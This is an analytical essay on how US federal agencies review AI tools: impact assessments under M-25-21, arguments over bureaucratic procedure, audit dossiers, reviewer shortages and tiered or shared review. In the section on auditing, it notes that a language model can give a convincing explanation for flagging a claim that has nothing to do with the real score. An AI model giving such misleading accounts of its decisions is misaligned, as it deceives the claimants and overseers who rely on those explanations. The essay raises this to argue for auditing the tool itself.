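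If the programme's scanners differed from the Swedish ones and the tool detected only 68 per cent of cancers, the programme would find 58 fewer cancers each year than its radiologists do now, and it might take two years to notice. The table compares three choices, using the higher estimate of the benefit and assuming that either kind of review would reveal the poor performance.

| Choice | Cancers missed needlessly if the tool works as in Sweden | Cancers missed needlessly if it detects only 68 per cent |
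|---|---|---|
| Use the tool at once | 0 | 116 |
| Test it locally for three months first | 17 | 0 |
| Wait a year for approval | 67 | 0 |

On these figures, a three-month test is better than immediate use if the chance of poor local performance is more than about one in eight. A year's wait is better than immediate use only if that chance is more than about one in three, and it is never better than the short test. The programme could do better still by running the tool on stored scans from patients with known outcomes, which might take only a few weeks.

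The example strongly supports faster review, but it depends on a trial that was itself a demanding check. Without the trial, nobody would know that delay did any harm. There is no such evidence for the fraud-ranking tool, so its supporters can't yet say how much honest claimants lose while the agency tests it.

### The argument over procedure

Lawyers were debating whether procedure makes government too slow long before agencies began buying AI. In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley (2019) argued that American progressives trust procedure too much. Each requirement takes staff away from an agency's main work, and requirements that seem reasonable individually become a serious burden together. Managers oversee many projects, so even a small task may wait for the one person who can approve it. Opponents can use the delay to lobby against a plan, or wait for an election to change the agency's leadership.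 Courts and the White House can block an agency's actions, but they seldom force an agency to act.

Bagley also doubts that procedure keeps powerful interests in check. He cites a study of the Environmental Protection Agency by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, who found that before the agency proposed rules, industry groups had 170 times as many contacts with it as public interest groups did. He advises treating new procedures with suspicion and reviewing old ones with a view to cutting them.

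The point about managers applies well to AI, since an impact assessment can wait weeks for an independent reviewer, but the point about courts applies less well because nobody can sue to enforce M-25-21. Bagley was also concerned mainly with government's power to regulate companies, which can afford to exploit every procedural step, whereas the safeguards on a fraud tool mostly protect claimants with little money and no lobbyist. Bagley accepts that any large organisation needs internal procedures, so the argument doesn't imply that an agency should launch the tool untested.

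Many of the replies accept much of this diagnosis. Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, agreed with Bagley and proposed using the text of the Administrative Procedure Act to decide which procedures are binding. Mechanick (2026), in *The false choice between creating abundance and constraining autocracy*, complains that critics of procedure have too often been purely negative. Mechanick would keep the Act's core requirements, including reasoned decisions that people can challenge in court, but repeal many of the extra studies and consultations that Congress has added since the 1960s. For example, a Federal Trade Commission rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel took more than five years, and a court then struck it down because the agency had skipped an early analysis.

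An AI impact assessment resembles one of those extra studies. But Mechanick would still require rigorous analysis for a small set of especially important decisions, and OMB tries to define such a set with its high-impact category. Mechanick also opposes making procedures unenforceable in court, as those in M-25-21 already are, because that weakens the useful ones along with the useless ones.

Burke and Barnes, in an essay for the Niskanen Center, argue that Americans rely on procedure and lawsuits because they distrust central authority. In their example, Congress authorised the deepening of Oakland's harbour in 1986. Opponents sued over one disposal site after another for the dredged mud, and the port finished the work in 1995 after dumping some of the mud where it had first proposed. No proceeding established that the disposal plans were environmentally dangerous. Burke and Barnes argue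 that anyone who wants to remove procedures like these has to offer an authority that people will accept instead. This is difficult for an agency to do when it wants claimants to trust a score they can't see.

Experiments have also tested Bagley's doubts about legitimacy. In *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, Feinstein and Walters had 5,805 people read about agency decisions that differed in how the public could take part. Most kinds of participation made people view an agency more favourably. In one experiment, where participants chose between processes of different lengths, they accepted delays well beyond the usual length of a rulemaking to get the most popular kinds. People cared most about balanced groups of commenters, real deliberation and an official advocate for the public, and least about ordinary notice-and-comment. The delays were hypothetical, which makes them easier to accept,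 and the experiments measured how people judge an agency, not whether its decisions improve. Still, the results suggest that an agency could lose public support by cutting participation to save time.

### Whether procedure causes the delay

The evidence that procedure slows rulemaking is mixed. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, studied all federal agencies since 1983 and found no sign that procedures systematically hampered them. Pierce (2014), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, responded to related work by the same researchers, arguing that it did not undermine the case that procedure has made rulemaking slow and costly. Bagley adds that counting rules can mislead, because the main worry is about rules with large economic effects. An agency might also issue several weak rules to avoid a fight over a strong one.

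Most rules don't take very long. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found a median of 401 days from the first official notice to the final rule. About 46 per cent took less than a year, and around 11 per cent took more than five. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) warns against drawing conclusions from any single rule. A rule that spent years in White House review may have been stuck because of the review or because the agency couldn't agree on a policy.

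Agencies also sometimes delay on purpose. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking*, an analysis of more than 11,000 rules, found evidence that agencies rush when the political climate suits them and wait when it doesn't. Removing a procedure would not speed up an agency that was waiting for a friendlier Congress.

Speed may have drawbacks too. *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* examined economically significant rules proposed over four years. Agencies finished sooner when they closely involved more kinds of staff, but the rules they completed faster appeared more likely to lose in court. The faster rules may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that speed caused the losses.

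All of this evidence is indirect, because agencies rarely make rules before using AI. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of impact assessments or security authorisations, although agencies must know when each one began and ended.

### Auditing the tool instead of explaining each decision

Caputo proposes changing what courts examine. An agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" describing the AI's purpose, its data, its error rates for different groups, attempts to make it fail, and every later change. If independent auditors confirmed that the system met set standards, a court would presume the technical parts of the agency's decision were reasonable. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a much higher rate of false flags for older people.

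This could save a lot of work, because one audit can cover every claim the ranking tool scores. The audit would also be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, since a language model can give a convincing reason for flagging a claim even when that reason had nothing to do with the score.

One objection to the dossier is that it adds paperwork. Caputo lists nine parts, two more than M-25-21 requires in an impact assessment, though agencies could write less about low-stakes systems. Caputo acknowledges that the proposal works only if the cost of auditing grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If the two grow together, the dossier becomes "another sediment layer" on top of the existing procedures. Agencies would have to try the proposal to find out whether it works, and they would need auditors first.

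### Who is left to do the checks

According to Brookings, the average large agency reported 211 AI uses in 2025, the average midsize agency 48 and the average small agency five. Small agencies, those with fewer than 1,000 employees, accounted for only 2 per cent of reported uses. But a small agency can make serious decisions. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, for example, supervises people on probation and parole in Washington. Langevin found that it was still developing its waiver process and its AI governance body.

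Across government, about one AI use in eight is high-impact. At that rate, the average large agency would have 26 high-impact uses and a small agency perhaps one. Suppose a competent assessment takes a specialist three weeks. The large agency would need 78 weeks of work a year, which two full-time employees could handle. The small agency can't easily hire a specialist for only three weeks a year, so it would do better to borrow one from a larger agency or a central team.

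The government has been losing the people who could do this work. Langevin reports that 317,000 federal workers left in 2025. Most did not work on AI, but the government also made deep cuts to 18F, a digital team at the General Services Administration, and to Homeland Security's AI Corps. Many recent AI hires were still on probation, so they were easy to dismiss. Brookings counted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026. Some of the officials GAO interviewed at four large agencies (Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration) said they had difficulty reaching AI experts when buying tools, according to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026).

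At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore", Will reports. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, a strong risk management framework and continuous monitoring of the networks and tools. He also called for regulation of AI. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop at the same event and compared AI to a gun in the hands of a child.

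Rojas was speaking as an IT and security official, and his view is reasonable for some of that work. Nobody can read every alert on a large network, and an agent that can only sort alerts can do only limited harm. The argument is much weaker for a tool that affects someone's benefits. If that tool is high-impact, an agency that can't oversee it needs a waiver. A lack of staff alone doesn't qualify it for one, although an official might argue that hiring reviewers would unacceptably impede critical operations.

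A shortage of reviewers is a good reason to stop reviewing trivial tools but not consequential ones, especially when the government created much of the shortage itself. If each review took one person three weeks, the 215 high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs would need about 14 full-time reviewers, a tiny number for such a large department. Hiring them would take time, because federal recruitment is slow and companies pay more. In the meantime, an agency could launch fewer consequential tools at once. It could also use AI to run tests and compare error rates, as long as a person with the authority to stop the tool reads the results.

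### Ways to save time and keep the scrutiny

Agencies have several ways to reduce the work without simply dropping a check.

| Design | How it saves time | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assessment | Several agencies rely on one review | One mistake spreads, or local conditions differ |
| Group approval | One decision covers similar uses | Officials overlook a difference that matters |
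| Continuous monitoring | The agency launches sooner and keeps testing | People suffer harm before anyone notices |
| Tiered review | Reviewers concentrate on the riskiest uses | Officials put a risky tool in a low tier |

Shared assessment has the longest record, because FedRAMP already relies on it. According to FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds*, GAO found that agencies were using the programme more, but problems with time and cost persisted. The Microsoft case showed how one department's approval can spread a doubtful product. For AI, agencies could share a vendor's test results and findings from trials like the Swedish one, but each would still need to run a short test on its own data. Even basic sharing is not yet routine. According to Nextgov, GAO concluded in an April 2026 report that agencies need to do more to share what they learn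 from buying AI.

There is little evidence about group approval for AI, though OMB encourages it in M-25-21. The Paperwork Reduction Act offers a precedent, because it lets OMB grant a generic clearance for a set of similar, low-burden surveys instead of putting each one through the full process. A single approval could sensibly cover 12 offices that use the same chatbot to summarise internal meetings, but it should not extend to a thirteenth that uses it to summarise benefit claims. The Justice Department gave the same explanation for 32 different tools, which suggests that a group decision can easily replace thought about individual cases.

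Continuous monitoring can find problems that no test before launch could reveal. Caputo gives the example of a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which might perform poorly on claims involving long COVID. FedRAMP's emergency message to vendors also exposed a weakness that paperwork had missed. But GAO's review of cloud systems showed that agencies don't always do the monitoring they are supposed to. Monitoring works best as a substitute for early review when errors appear quickly and staff can reverse them. A misfiled email meets both conditions, but a delayed benefit payment may not, because paying the money later doesn't undo an eviction caused by the delay.

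Tiered review makes sense when reviewers are scarce, and the mammography example supports using a short test rather than a long one, even for serious uses. M-25-21 already has two tiers and Canada has four, but no study seems to have compared their results. Caputo suggests adding central review for the AI systems with the greatest impact, modelled on the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of OMB that reviews significant regulations. Bagley calls that office a notorious bottleneck, with about four dozen employees reviewing 415 to 831 significant actions a year. A central office for AI would not have to review all 445 high-impact uses every year, but without a comparable staff it could handle only the riskiest few dozen before it too became a bottleneck.
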